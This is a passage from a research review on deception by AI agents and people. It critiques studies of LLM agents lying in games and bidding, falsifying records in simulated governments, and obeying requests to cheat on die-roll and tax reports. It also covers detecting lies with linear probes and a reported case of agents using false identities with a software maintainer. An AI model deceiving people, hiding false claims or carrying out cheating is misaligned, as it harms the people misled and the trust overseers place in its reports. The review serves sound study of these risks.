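The disadvantage is that nobody can simply look up what such an agent believes. The software car dealer's belief base lists the BMW as unsafe, so its answer "safe" is certainly a lie. A language model stores what it has learned in billions of numbers, none of which is labelled as a belief about the BMW, so researchers have to infer from its words and actions whether it deceived anyone.

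When an agent deceives, researchers have to consider why. If they prompted it to lie, its lies show that it follows instructions. If lying helps it win, its lies may show only that it has understood the game. Deception that nobody requested or rewarded would be better evidence of a tendency in the model itself.

### Deceivers that follow instructions

*CONSCIENTIA* (Sinha, Das and colleagues, 2026) simulates a simplified New York in which 150 "Blue" agents try to reach their destinations and 100 "Red" agents earn advertising money by sending them past billboards. All the agents run on Qwen3-4B, a small model. The Red agents' prompt describes them as con artists and includes the instruction "Don't hesitate to lie". The experiment therefore tests how well the Blue agents cope with deception, but gives little evidence of whether the model would deceive without being told to.

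After each simulation, the researchers retrained both groups with Kahneman–Tversky Optimization, a method that uses examples labelled desirable or undesirable to make the model more likely to produce the desirable kind. Each round used 3,600 desirable and 1,500 undesirable examples, some of them written by a larger model. The table compares the original model with generation 8, the safest, and generation 10, which reached its destinations most often.

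| Blue agents | Original | Generation 8 | Generation 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reached their destination | 46.0% | 44.7% | 57.3% |
| Visited a billboard | 76.0% | 70.7% | 76.0% |
| Reached their destination without visiting a billboard | 17.3% | 24.0% | 18.0% |
| Followed a Red agent's suggestion to visit a billboard | 6.6% | 6.1% | 7.3% |
| Followed another Blue agent's helpful suggestion | 11.8% | 16.9% | 16.5% |

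Sinha and colleagues conclude that training made the agents more successful and more selective in their trust, but left them highly vulnerable to persuasion. The improvements may be partly luck, because each generation made only 150 journeys. The rise from 46.0% to 57.3% is about two standard errors, and generation 10 was the best of nine. The fall in billboard visits by generation 8 is only about one standard error.

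The vulnerability is also hard to measure, because the researchers count every visit to a billboard as a sign of susceptibility. Of the Blue agents that never met a Red agent, 49.5% visited a billboard, compared with 56.6% of those that met a Red agent once and 94.8% of those that did so several times. Repeated persuasion may well have caused part of that increase, but an agent that gets lost also travels further, so it has more chances both to meet Red agents and to pass billboards.

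Blue agents rejected over 90% of bad suggestions, but they also rejected over 80% of helpful ones, so the first figure is weak evidence of good judgement. Their slightly greater trust in each other may come from the prompts. Blue agents are not supposed to know who is Red, but their prompt mentions a shared objective only when the other agent is also Blue. Neither version of the prompt includes an instruction to avoid billboards.

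### Deception that helps an agent win

Milkowski and Weninger gave some of their agents a role in which honesty would be a losing strategy, without instructing any of them to lie. The agents, which run on Llama 3.2, play a text version of *Among Us*. Most are Crewmates, who win by completing tasks or voting out all the Impostors. The Impostors secretly kill Crewmates and win once they match the surviving Crewmates in number. When somebody finds a body or calls a meeting, each survivor speaks in three rounds of discussion and then votes on whom to eject.

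The researchers ran 1,100 games, 100 for each of 11 combinations of group size and number of Impostors. Impostors won more often than Crewmates, especially when there were several of them. Crews that ejected more players tended to win, partly because ejecting every Impostor ends the game. The number of discussions and the length of the messages made almost no difference. Since the program prompted every survivor to speak in every round, these results don't show whether an agent would gain by choosing to talk more or stay silent.

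Milkowski and Weninger classified the agents' messages by speech act and by the forms of deception in interpersonal deception theory. About 98% of messages were directives, such as a suggestion to check a particular room. Impostors made slightly more factual assertions than Crewmates (1.7% of messages against 0.5%), for instance to deny an accusation. Of the messages classified as deceptive, 91.2% were equivocation (vague or evasive language), 2.2% were false statements and 0.7% concealed something. The rest could not be classified.

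None of these forms predicted who won. Equivocation was more common in games with more ejections (a correlation of 0.56), which the researchers attribute to social pressure. But longer games have more meetings, and so more equivocation and more ejections.

An honest agent has a better chance in the bidding game in *Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026). Two agents compete for a client's contract in each of 50 scenarios, and each agent has a private profile of its real abilities, costs and deadlines. The bidders ran on GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 and three other models that ranked highly in October 2025, though companies have since released stronger ones. GPT-4o played both the client, who sees only the bids, and an auditor, who compares the bids with the profiles.

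Even when the prompt did not mention deception, the auditor found at least one false claim in 84–94% of sessions with a single round of bids, depending on the model. Explicit permission to deceive raised this to 90–98%. In longer exchanges, permission lowered the reported win rate in six of seven pairs of models and did not raise it in the seventh.

Ying and colleagues then let agents review a session and rewrite their own instructions. After one such revision, the win rate of Alibaba's Qwen3-Max-Preview rose from 12% to 56% when deception was allowed, and its bids contained more false claims. The researchers call deception an evolutionarily stable strategy, which means that a rare honest agent could not displace deceivers. One revision cannot show this, though it can show that an agent has become better at deceiving.

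*Hidden in Plain Text* (Kao, 2026) compared language models with people playing Mafia, a party game similar to Werewolf. GPT-4o agents played 35 games, and another model, GPT-4 Turbo, read the transcripts and guessed who was in the mafia. Its guesses were less accurate than for games played by people. Kao takes this as a sign that the models deceived better. It could also mean that the innocent players revealed less, for example because everyone wrote in the same style.

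People and models played separate games in that comparison. None of the experiments in this section put people and models in the same game, although Milkowski and Weninger recommend doing so next.

### Lying without permission

*Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing whether agents deceive unprompted. Its game has 20 agents running on GPT-5 mini, each linked to about five neighbours. The game lasts up to 40 turns, during which agents build industry and armies and can attack a neighbour to take its industry. Polluting industry uses up a shared biosphere, and so do armies that exceed an agent's green industry. If the biosphere runs out, everybody loses. Agents can win together by surviving to the last turn, or alone by eliminating everyone else.

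The researchers also tell the agents that green industry can restore the biosphere, although the rules prevent it. Every run includes this falsehood, so the experiment can't show whether being misinformed makes agents lie more.

After 96 exploratory runs, the researchers focused on settings in which agents can see their neighbours' resources and announce whom they will attack next turn. An announcement counts as a lie if the agent then does something else. Of about 18,700 announcements, 44% were lies when the prompt did not mention lying and 65% when the prompt allowed it.

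Most of these mismatches were bluffs, in which the threatened attack never came, or diversions, in which the agent attacked someone else. Permission doubled diversions from 17% to 34% of announcements. Promising peace and then attacking made up at most about 2%. Even treacherous agents would have a low figure if they rarely promised peace, so the share of peace promises that agents broke would be more informative.

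In some runs, agents could also see how often each neighbour's past announcements had matched its actions. This reputation memory hardly changed the overall lie rate, though it made broken promises of peace rarer. It did help to preserve the biosphere:

| Share of the biosphere left at the end | No reputation memory | Reputation memory |
|---|---|---|
| Lying not mentioned | 40% | 54% |
| Lying permitted | 46% | 61% |

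When agents had memory, no run exhausted the biosphere, compared with 13% of runs without it. Perhaps agents used the record to decide whom to believe, which could reduce the harm from lies without making them less common. The experiment doesn't test this explanation.

Allowing announcements reduced the share of runs that ended in extinction from 40% to 7%, but the share of agents still alive at the end fell from 65% to 35%, and attacks rose slightly, from 303 to 334 per run.

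According to the paper's abstract, telling agents how much of the biosphere remained also reduced its depletion, but the detailed results show the opposite. In runs that started with a large biosphere, 73% was left when agents didn't know the level and 57% when they did. In runs that started with a small one, all the agents died out either way, although knowing the level reduced attacks from 284 to 223. The lie rate stayed between 65% and 70% throughout. Each condition had only five runs.

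Nobody told the agents to tell the lies in the 44%, but the game gave them a reason to, because an agent that misleads a rival about its next target may catch it unprepared. The game therefore shows at most that agents deceive without instructions when they are competing. The bidding game supports the same conclusion with stronger models. Neither game shows that a model would deceive if it had nothing to gain.

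### Misconduct in simulated governments

Rules and oversight might restrain agents that would otherwise deceive. Vedanta S P and Kumaraguru (2026), in *I Can't Believe It's Corrupt*, simulated governments in which 21 to 28 agents played institutions such as a treasury or a parliament. They measured corruption in general, which includes theft and favouritism as well as some forms of deception, such as falsifying records.

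Six models each played under three invented constitutions, labelled communist, socialist and federal. The researchers ran each combination 8 to 12 times, for 180 runs in all. Another model, Gemini 3 Flash, scored each segment of the transcripts for signs of corruption. A run counted as a governance failure if any segment's score exceeded a threshold.

| Runs with a governance failure | Communist | Socialist | Federal |
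|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 87.5% | 30% | 75% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 40% | 10% | 80% |
| Four Qwen3.5 models | 100% | 70–100% | 90–100% |

Vedanta S P and Kumaraguru conclude that, except where failure was almost universal, the structure of government mattered more than the choice of model. The evidence for this is weak because there were so few runs. The 95% confidence interval for GPT-5 mini's 30% rate extends from 7% to 65%, and the interval for its 87.5% rate starts at 47%. Vedanta S P and Kumaraguru attribute the socialist template's results to shared authority and collective oversight. But the federal template also divides power between branches that check one another, and it had some of the highest failure rates.

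The scoring probably overstates the number of failed runs, because a single false alarm is enough to count a run as failed. The study covers 28,112 segments, or roughly 150 per run. If the judge wrongly flagged 1% of clean segments, nearly four runs in five would contain a false alarm. People who checked 200 segments agreed with 82% of the judge's flags, and the judge found 74% of the segments they considered corrupt. The researchers infer that their rates are slightly too low, which may be true for segments but probably isn't for runs.

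The judge may also confuse an agent that reports corruption with one that commits it. One of the paper's positive examples is a sentence about fuel syndicates bribing transport officers. The agents in these simulations are institutions, so an honest ministry could have written that sentence.

The paper also claims that simple safeguards, such as a charter banning bribes and conflicts of interest, sometimes reduce the risk. It gives no figures for this, and its table of individual safeguards lists every test as not run.

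### Labelling deception in generated text

None of these studies measures both the belief and the intention that the functional definition of deception requires. In the biosphere game, an agent might announce an attack on A and mean it, then see that A has enlarged its army and attack B instead. The researchers would record this as a lie, so the 44% combines changes of plan with announcements intended to mislead. Forgetting is a less likely explanation, because the program reminds each agent of its last announcement.

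The bidding game has a better measure, because the auditor can compare each claim with facts in the bidder's own prompt. A bidder that promises delivery in two weeks when its profile gives six weeks has made a false statement despite having the correct figure. It may still not be lying, because models learn from a lot of sales writing in which nearly every firm is described as experienced and punctual. A bidder that reproduces this style without consulting its profile is closer to bullshitting.

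Labels are least reliable for vague language. One of Milkowski and Weninger's examples of equivocation is "I was near Storage earlier, but I didn't really see what happened." The speaker could be an Impostor hiding a murder or a Crewmate telling the truth. Their published list of categories has no label for an honest message. The finding that agents prefer evasion to lies may therefore partly reflect how often language models are vague.

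The researchers used Gemini to assign the labels, after checking it against two human coders on 50 messages. For forms of deception, it agreed with the coders 86% of the time, more often than they agreed with each other (73%). It gave 87.2% of messages the same label in all three passes over the data. The labels are therefore consistent, but Gemini could still give a vague honest message the same wrong label every time.

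The speech-act labels were less consistent, with all three passes agreeing on only 40.9% of messages. This is hard to reconcile with the finding that 98% of messages were directives, because three passes that each labelled 98% of messages as directives would all agree on at least 94%. The human coders agreed on 72% of their sample, but if both had found 98% directives, they would have agreed on at least 96%. The true share of directives is probably lower than 98%, and the small difference between Impostors and Crewmates may not be reliable.

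Using several judges can reveal such problems but doesn't solve them. Sinha and colleagues had three language models rate how easily Blue agents were manipulated. The models' agreement was only 0.20, on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect agreement. It was 0.65 when they rated how directly an agent pursued its destination. The researchers therefore treat the manipulation ratings as illustrations and rely mainly on the agents' recorded movements.

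Prompts also affect the results. Adding a statement that lying was allowed raised the lie rate in the biosphere game by 21 percentage points. Bhandary and colleagues don't print their full prompts, so other researchers cannot check whether the rest of the wording encouraged threats or tricks. Vedanta S P and Kumaraguru tested one aspect of their wording by removing the names of the political systems. They found a similar pattern of failures, but only tried this with GPT-5 mini.

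A model may also have learned from the many published games of Mafia and *Among Us*, and from advice on how to play an impostor. It could then produce a plausible alibi because impostors in such texts usually do, without working out what the other players believe. This matters little for measuring harm, since the alibi might fool the others just as well, but it matters more for studying theory of mind. An unfamiliar game with unusual rules would test theory of mind better, because copying what past players have said would be less useful.

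### Baselines and private reasoning

Researchers can reduce some of this uncertainty by comparing language models with agents whose rules they know. Bhandary and colleagues ran the biosphere game with simple agents that had fixed preferences for production and attack. They varied these preferences at random and selected the 1% of simulations that best matched the language models' resource use and attack rate. The selected agents reproduced the overall trends but not the effects of changing the prompt, for example to permit lying.

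This suggests that much of what happened to the biosphere can be explained without language. The rule-based agents make no announcements, however, so comparing against them can't help explain the lies. A more useful baseline for that would be an agent that honestly announces its current plan and then chooses again next turn. If 40% of its announcements also failed to match its actions, changes of plan could account for most of the language models' 44% mismatch rate, but if only 5% did, changes of plan would explain very little of it.

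Private reasoning offers more direct evidence of intention. Many simulations ask the model to write down its thinking before it speaks, in text the other agents can't see. If an Impostor writes that it must hide a killing in Electrical, then claims in the meeting to have been in Medbay, the two statements together are much stronger evidence of a lie than the alibi alone. Milkowski and Weninger recorded such text but classified only what agents said in meetings.

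A model's written reasoning may not reflect how it produced its answer, and Sinha and colleagues cite a warning against equating the two. An agent's private text can also be misleading about its deception. Ying and colleagues report that some of their bidders justified their false claims or denied having made them, so a search for admissions would miss these agents. When an agent is instructed in its prompt to lie, as the Red agents are, its private plans to mislead may only repeat that instruction.

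Another approach is to examine the numbers inside the model while it generates a message. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso detected deception in *Among Us* this way, according to *Lies We Can See* (2026), a later paper that extends games of this kind to agents that process images. One of their tools was a linear probe, a simple program trained to recognise internal patterns that accompany deceptive messages.

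A probe doesn't depend on what the agent admits, but it has to be trained on labelled examples. A false alibi is easy to label because the game's records show where the agent was, but those records usually aren't enough to tell whether an evasive answer was meant to mislead.

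## How do real people behave with machines that can deceive?

The simulated people in these models react to deception by rules that a modeller wrote or a language model learned, and real people may react differently. Modellers also have to set how far agents trust one another, how much they lose by deceiving and how readily they hand tasks to machines, and most modellers of deception have chosen these values themselves. Mirsky and colleagues accept simulated partners as a way to find failures, but not as a substitute for evidence from people about trust.

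*Unraveling the Tapestry of Deception and Personality* (Jahan and Mell, 2024) compared how necessary people considered deception in a negotiation with how they behaved, and reported that the two could differ. Someone who disapproves of lying may still lie for money, so a model of what people do should rely on experiments with real incentives, where these exist, rather than on stated attitudes.

### When people know that their partner is a bot

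*Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation* (Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues, 2019) tested whether people cooperate less with a machine when they know it is a machine. The researchers recruited 698 people online in the United States and Canada, who each played at least 50 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma with the same partner. Half played with another person, and half with S++, a learning algorithm that rewards cooperation, tentatively forgives lapses and punishes prolonged defection. In each group, the researchers told about half the participants the truth about their partner and misled the rest.

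Participants cooperated in 46% of their decisions when the partner was a bot and 41% when it was a person. But believing that the partner was a bot, whether or not it was, reduced cooperation by about ten percentage points. A bot that passed as human therefore did better than a real person, but it lost this advantage when participants knew it was a bot.

The label had no significant effect in the first round but did in the second and third, even after controlling for the partner's earlier moves. Participants apparently began with similar trust in both kinds of partner, then responded less generously to supposed bots even when they had behaved the same way. The partner's conduct still mattered more than the label, and in the second round its first move had about twice as much effect.

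Neither experience nor advice removed the penalty. The researchers told another 190 people that they were playing with a bot and that people do better if they treat it as a human. This group cooperated about as much as people who were told only that it was a bot.

Part of the penalty may come from the algorithm. S++ keeps a target payoff that falls when its partner defects, and the lower the target, the less likely S++ is to seek mutual cooperation. The target fell further when people knew they were playing with a bot, so each side's lack of cooperation may have reinforced the other's.

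The experiment has other limits. The researchers checked that participants remembered the label, but not that they believed it. The bots could choose moves but not talk. The games took place in December 2017 and January 2018, when few people had held a long conversation with a machine, so the penalty may have changed since. The penalty may also be specific to cooperation. *Decoding Negotiation Dynamics* (Jahan and Mell, 2025), a later negotiation experiment, found that the opponent's identity did not significantly affect how much people deceived, although they were more emotionally engaged with a human opponent.

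If the penalty is real, a bot that admits to being a machine also leaves its users worse off, since participants who cooperated more with the bot earned more (a correlation of 0.58). Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues therefore ask whether people might agree to let some machines hide what they are. A machine cannot ask for permission during a conversation without revealing the secret, so people would have to agree on a general policy in advance. The researchers compare this with orchestras that audition musicians behind a screen. They acknowledge that a screen also makes hiring fairer, whereas disguising a machine may conflict with respect for the people who deal with it. A further objection is that a bot written to exploit people could use the same disguise. The experiment used S++, which rewards cooperation, and did not include an exploitative bot.

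A modeller could use this result to give declared machines a lower level of trust than people. The 2021 public goods simulation instead has one level of trust for the whole population, and people in the Deceiver's Game respond to machines exactly as they do to one another. In the earlier public goods example, lowering trust from 0.8 to 0.7 would raise a deceiver's cost from 11 to 14.5 and reduce its payoff from 1.54 to 1.40. A deceptive machine would then gain 0.14 by passing as human. This assumes that ten points of cooperation correspond to 0.1 of trust, which the experiment does not show.

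### Cheating through a machine

People can also use machines to deceive others. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, using a task in which participants saw ten die rolls and reported each one, earning as many cents as the number they reported. Everyone saw the same rolls, which added up to 35, so an honest participant earned 35 cents and one who reported ten sixes earned 60.

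In the first study, 597 Americans either reported the rolls themselves or instructed a simple program to do it. The form of the instructions made a large difference:

| Who reports | What the participant does | Honest participants |
|---|---|---|
| The participant | Enters each number | About 95% |
| A program that follows rules | States which number to report for each possible roll | About 75% |
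| A program that learns from examples | Picks one of three sets of example reports: honest, partly inflated or all sixes | About 50% |
| A program with a goal | Sets a dial with seven positions from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit" | About 15% |

A second study let 801 people choose whether to delegate. Those who delegated were about as honest as participants in the first study who had used the same kind of program.

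Köbis and colleagues attribute the pattern to the discomfort of seeing oneself, or being seen, as dishonest. Someone who writes "if the roll is 1, report 6" has to spell out a lie, while someone who turns a dial towards profit can leave the method to the program. This explains why honesty was lowest with the dial, but not why it fell from 95% to 75% when participants had to write explicit rules. The researchers had not expected that fall. They also asked participants about guilt, responsibility and fear of punishment, and found no clear pattern in the answers.

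The figure for the dial probably overstates how many people wanted to cheat. Only one of its seven positions counts as honest, so participants who chose at random would appear honest 14% of the time, almost exactly the observed rate. With the three sets of examples, they would appear honest 33% of the time. The researchers found the same main results when they analysed the reported numbers instead of these categories, but random settings of the dial would inflate those numbers too. Repeating the experiment with a dial on which most positions were honest would help.

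The task measures willingness to make a false report, not success in deceiving anyone. The researchers controlled the screen that showed the rolls, so they could tell who had lied. Köbis and colleagues note that people tend to be more honest when researchers can check their reports. They also cite studies in which cheating in such tasks predicted fare-dodging, misconduct at school and deceptive selling.

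Modellers can use these results to set the cost of deceiving. Participants who reported their own rolls honestly gave up 25 cents, so discomfort or fear of exposure must have outweighed that sum for them. Repeating the experiment with larger sums would show how this cost varies between people, whereas most of the population models give every deceiver the same cost.

In the Deceiver's Game, lowering the cost of deceiving changes the share of deceivers only if that cost falls below the cost of checking. If delegation reduced the cost of deceiving from 0.4 to 0.3, investigators would rise from 20% to 40% of the population and truth-tellers would fall from 30% to 10%. Song and colleagues cite experiments on delegation but do not use them to set the cost. The die-roll results cannot test the game's prediction, because nobody in that task could investigate.

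In the second study, about half the participants delegated the task, whichever kind of program was available. The researchers had predicted that more would do so when the program let them cheat without saying so. In the later studies, 74% of participants said they would prefer to do such a task themselves in future.

### Human and machine agents with the same orders

Köbis and colleagues compared human and machine agents by asking 390 people to write instructions in ordinary language for both. Another 975 people acted as the human agents and earned more if they followed the instructions. The machine agents were language models, first GPT-4 and then GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

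About a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, by their writers' own account, with no significant difference between instructions written for people and those written for machines. But when the instructions asked for full cheating, human agents complied about 40% of the time and machines about 95%. The difference persisted when each kind of agent received instructions written for the other.

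Machines could therefore increase cheating even if people asked them to cheat no more often than they would ask a person. About 14% of the instructions for machines asked for full cheating. If every principal (a person who delegates a task) used a human agent and asked for full cheating at the same rate, about 0.14 × 0.40 = 6% of the tasks would end in full cheating. With machine agents, the figure would be 0.14 × 0.95 = 13%.

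A second task gave a less simple picture. Participants earned money by sorting numbers and then declared their income for a 35% tax, which went to the Red Cross. When a principal wanted the agent to declare nothing, the agents did the following:

| Agent | Declared all the income | Declared part of it | Declared nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 35% | 39% | 26% |
| Machine | 35% | 4% | 61% |

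People and machines were equally likely to be completely honest. But many people compromised by hiding only some of the income, whereas machines nearly always hid all of it or none. A model in which agents either obey or refuse would leave out these compromises.

In this task, principals did ask for slightly more cheating from machines than from humans. They wanted machine agents to declare 82.9% of the income on average, and human agents 85.0%. The difference is small for an individual, but Köbis and colleagues point out that it could matter to a tax authority.

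The researchers also tested whether warnings would restrain the machines. A general reminder about fairness and integrity had little effect on the three newer models in the die-roll task. An explicit ban on misreporting the rolls, added at the end of the principal's instructions, worked best. This is hard to apply widely, since someone has to write a ban for every task. Companies have since released models that may comply more or less often, so the comparison is more useful as a method than as an estimate for current systems.

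None of the population models described earlier separates the person who wants a deception (the principal) from the agent that carries it out. To use these results, a model would need the probabilities that a principal asks for deception and that the agent complies, and perhaps a rule for how principals choose agents. In a supplementary experiment, principals who could see agents' past reports preferred dishonest agents, and they were more likely to pick a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest person. This gives some support to the assumption, common in evolutionary simulations, that owners will adopt whatever program earns most.

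### What a hard negotiation teaches

Köbis and colleagues measured willingness to deceive at one moment, but that willingness can change with experience. Mell, Lucas and Gratch (2018), in *Welcome to the Real World*, studied people who could program an agent to negotiate for them, and concluded that real negotiating experience may affect which tactics people endorse. According to Sarkadi and colleagues' summary of the study, a tough negotiation with an agent made people more willing to endorse an agent deceiving on their behalf.

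The researchers continued this work with three experiments on when people would let an agent use ethically dubious tactics, according to *Series of studies reveal conditions under which humans more likely to have virtual intermediaries act deceptively*, from USC ICT, the research institute where they worked. In the resulting paper, *The Effects of Experience on Deception in Human-Agent Negotiation*, Mell, Lucas and colleagues (2020) concluded that endorsement of deception "can be predictably manipulated". Endorsing a tactic for one's agent is closer to behaviour than a general opinion about lying, because the agent may then use it, but it still differs from telling the lie oneself.

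This finding is relevant to how bad treatment spreads through a population. In the 2021 simulation, open free-riding lowers trust, and lower trust raises the cost of deceiving. If harsh opponents also make people more willing to deceive, the simulation leaves out an opposing effect. A modeller could represent this effect by lowering an agent's cost of deceiving after each bad encounter, at a rate taken from experiments. Neither the public goods simulation nor the Deceiver's Game does this.

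### What people say about deceptive machines

In *Should My Agent Lie for Me?*, Sarkadi and colleagues asked people to judge workplace deception. They recruited 810 Americans online and kept the 424 who passed their attention checks. Each participant read five stories, one each about a secretary, a marketing expert, a lawyer, a drug company spokesperson and a government spokesperson. For some participants the deceiver in every story was a person, and for the others it was an AI system. They also varied whether the participant benefited from the deception, was its target or had no part in it.

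In one story, which resembles the car seller's half-truth, a marketing machine never gives false information. But it detects that many people think a quarter is more than a third, and designs misleading offers that exploit this mistake.

Participants rated, on scales from 0 to 10, how permissible they found the deceiver's behaviour, how far they trusted it and how willing they were to acquire its services. Their ratings were almost the same for human and machine deceivers. The estimated differences were 0.03 points or less, and the margins of error make a gap of more than about half a point unlikely. Participants who rated themselves as more religious or of higher social status were more accepting of both kinds of deceiver.

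Participants held the person who benefited from the deception about half a point less responsible when a machine, rather than a person, had carried it out. This small effect fits the idea that delegating reduces the consequences of dishonesty, here by reducing other people's blame. The researchers also write that participants held the AI deceiver less responsible than the human one, but that difference was not statistically significant.

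The survey cannot show what people would do, because no participant had to buy a deceptive agent or live with the results of using one, and the sample was not representative of Americans. Its ratings could provide a first guess at people's willingness to adopt a deceptive machine, which evolutionary simulations usually derive from payoffs alone. Mirsky and colleagues point out that whether people ought to accept such agents is a separate question.

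In *Banal Deception & Human-AI Ecosystems*, Zhan, Xu and colleagues (2024) surveyed 220 ChatGPT users in Britain and the United States about deception they had already encountered, and interviewed 12 of them. The most common complaints were oversimplified answers (54%) and outdated ones (42%). These are banal deception at most, since nothing suggests an intent to mislead.

After a deceptive answer, 54% of the users said they kept using ChatGPT as before, 39% used it less and 7% stopped. Only 9% said they always checked its answers. In the interviews, most people said they checked when the matter was important. One admitted to accepting answers about unfamiliar subjects as true, where users are least able to spot errors.

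Zhan and colleagues selected people who said they had received a deceptive answer, so the survey can show how people react to deception they have discovered, but not how often users are deceived or how many never notice. The changes in use are also self-reported.

With this caution, the answers could help set how quickly people abandon the truth-default. Only 7% stopped, like the receiver in Alon and colleagues' ultimatum game, which refuses every offer once no honest explanation is left. Carrying on may be reasonable, since one bad answer after many good ones barely lowers a reputation score under the beta formula. In the 2021 simulation, discovering a deceiver does not lower trust at all.

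### Deception outside the laboratory

In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, reported that agents in its tests had used false identities when dealing with the maintainer of a real software project. The maintainer refused their code. The case shows that deception by an agent can reach people who never agreed to take part in an experiment, but one refusal is not enough to estimate how often such attempts succeed, and attempts that nobody notices go unrecorded. The case also suggests distinguishing between checking who someone is and checking what they offer, since a maintainer can inspect code whoever sends it. In the Deceiver's Game, an investigator has a single probability of catching a deceiver, so a modeller would need a separate value for each kind of check.

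## Can such a model explain a real case of deception?

Someone investigating how agents with false identities came to approach the software maintainer would want to know what caused the deception and what could have prevented it. According to Sarkadi, the historian John Ferris found that analysts and historians of deception try to answer these two questions. An interaction-level model can suggest why one lie worked but leaves out the society around it, while a population-level model leaves out the individual lie. DAMAS, a framework Sarkadi proposed in 2024, would combine both kinds of model and let intelligence analysts use them.

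### What the framework would contain

Sarkadi sets out three principles. First, the models must represent the environment, the agents, what the agents believe about one another, and how all of these change, so that users can ask what would have happened if something had been different. Second, the framework should be modular, so that a programmer can add a new type of deceiver without rewriting the rest. Third, people who don't build simulations should be able to use it. They could ask why an agent acted as it did and get an answer suited to what they already know.

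His example of a suitable design is JaCaMo, an existing platform for multi-agent systems that has separate layers for agents, environment and organisation. Programmers write the agents in Jason, the language used for the software car dealer, build their shared environment with CArtAgO, and describe their organisations with Moise. In a simulated marketplace, the dealer and the buyers would be agents, and the listings would be part of the environment. The company that runs the marketplace would be an organisation with rules about lying.

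The proposal doesn't specify how the two levels would exchange results, but one could supply a parameter for the other. In McNally and Jackson's model, with the numbers used earlier, deceivers spread among cooperators only if their disguises work more than two thirds of the time. The modeller has to choose this rate, but an interaction-level model could calculate it from how targets with different levels of trust respond to a particular lie. If the lie fooled 60% of them, the first deceiver would earn 0.92, less than the cooperators' 1, and its strategy would not spread. If it fooled 75%, the deceiver would earn 1.10 and cooperation would collapse.

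Existing models would be harder to combine because they use some terms, such as communicative skill, in different senses. Sarkadi also wants to draw on psychological theories that disagree about whether lying takes extra effort. The software car dealer already combines ideas from these theories, but a single agent cannot follow both where they conflict. Researchers could use a modular framework to build a version of the agent for each view and compare the results.

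As of October 2026, no one appears to have published a working version of DAMAS. Some possible parts are older than the proposal, including the dealer, the public goods simulation and a support tool for intelligence analysts that Toniolo and others described in 2015. Sarkadi's profile at the Royal Academy of Engineering describes a similar aim of generating narratives about interactions between agents to help analysts. But in their 2026 report, Mirsky, Sarkadi and colleagues still present models of reputation, persuasion and evolution as separate approaches, each with assumptions that researchers need to check.

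### How analysts compare explanations

Intelligence analysts often use the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses, a method Richards Heuer developed at the CIA. An analyst lists the possible explanations and the available evidence, then marks whether each piece of evidence fits each explanation. Evidence that fits every explanation doesn't help the analyst choose between them, so the analyst looks for evidence that fits only some, and prefers the explanation with the least evidence against it.

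The method is meant to reduce bias and mental effort, but Sarkadi reports that analysts find it tedious and demanding. With five explanations and 40 pieces of evidence, an analyst has to make 200 judgements. Sarkadi hopes software could take over much of this work.

The method is a form of inference to the best explanation, which means accepting the hypothesis that would explain the evidence better than its rivals. The best hypothesis considered can still be wrong if nobody thought of the right one. The victim in Alon and colleagues' bluffing game had the same problem, because its list of possible opponents did not include a bluffer.

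For complex cases, Sarkadi recommends an approach by Floris Bex that combines stories with arguments. The story is a chain of causes and effects that would explain what happened. The analyst supports each part of the story with an argument from evidence, which Bex calls anchoring. Anchoring makes it easy to see when a coherent story has a part with no evidence behind it.

### A false report from two accounts

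Suppose two accounts post on the same morning that a town's tap water is unsafe, when tests have found it clean. In one story, the owner of a local shop controls both accounts and invented the report to sell bottled water. In the other, a resident mistook last year's warning for a new one, and a neighbour repeated it in good faith. An analyst has five pieces of evidence:

| Evidence | Shop owner's lie | Residents' mistake |
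|---|---|---|
| The two posts have almost the same wording | Fits, if one person wrote both | Fits, if the neighbour copied the first post |
| The shop sold out of water that day | Fits | Fits, because the report frightened people |
| Both posts contain a misspelled street name from last year's warning | Fits, if the owner copied the warning to sound convincing | Fits |
| Both accounts logged in from the shop's office computer | Fits | Hard to explain |
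| An hour before the posts, the owner answered an email that gave the clean test results | Fits | Has no bearing |

Only the login record counts against the residents' story. Using Bex's approach, the analyst would argue from this record that the owner probably controlled both accounts, because whoever logs in to two accounts from one computer usually controls both. If somebody objected that an employee also used the computer, the analyst would have to find out who was in the shop.

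The login record does not show that the owner lied, because it also fits a third story in which the owner ran both accounts but misread the old warning. The email counts against this story because it shows that the owner knew the water was clean. The analyst also needs evidence of the owner's goal. The day's sales are weak evidence, since they would have risen anyway. An unusually large order of water the day before would be stronger evidence.

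A simulation could help the analyst judge how strongly a piece of evidence favours one story. Suppose the analyst considers the first two stories equally likely. If 90% of people who control two accounts would post nearly the same words on both, and 60% of honest neighbours would copy a post that closely, the similar wording raises the odds of a lie to only 1.5 to 1 (0.9 / 0.6). If the accounts share a computer in 50% of such lies but only 1% of such mistakes, the login record multiplies the odds by 50, to 75 to 1. This assumes that the two pieces of evidence are independent within each story.

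A good model of how people share posts could provide the percentages for the wording, but the login record has to come from the platform.

Deceivers can also plant evidence. *Analytic Abduction* (2026) describes "mimicry", in which an adversary imitates someone else's known behaviour so that investigators blame the wrong party. For example, a rival could have written the posts in the style of the shop's advertisements. It also describes "obfuscation", in which the adversary leaves evidence that fits no explanation well, so that investigators never reach a conclusion. Analysts therefore have reason to give more weight to evidence that is hard to fake.

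In a wargame experiment described in *Predicting Enemy's Actions Improves Commander Decision-Making* (2016), military researchers compared how well software and human staff detected deception. The team playing the enemy made nine feints. The software identified four and the staff three, a difference too small to show that either was better. A fuller comparison would also count how often each mistook a real attack for a feint.

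### Is a simple model too simple?

Sarkadi argues that most AI research on deception is reductionist. In his view, deception combines reasoning, communication and group behaviour, so a model of only one of these misses the whole. Logics of lying, for example, distinguish precisely between a lie and a half-truth but leave out degrees of trust, while models of strategy usually leave out what agents know. Sarkadi compares his argument with David Marr's, that neuroscientists cannot explain thinking by the activity of neurons alone.

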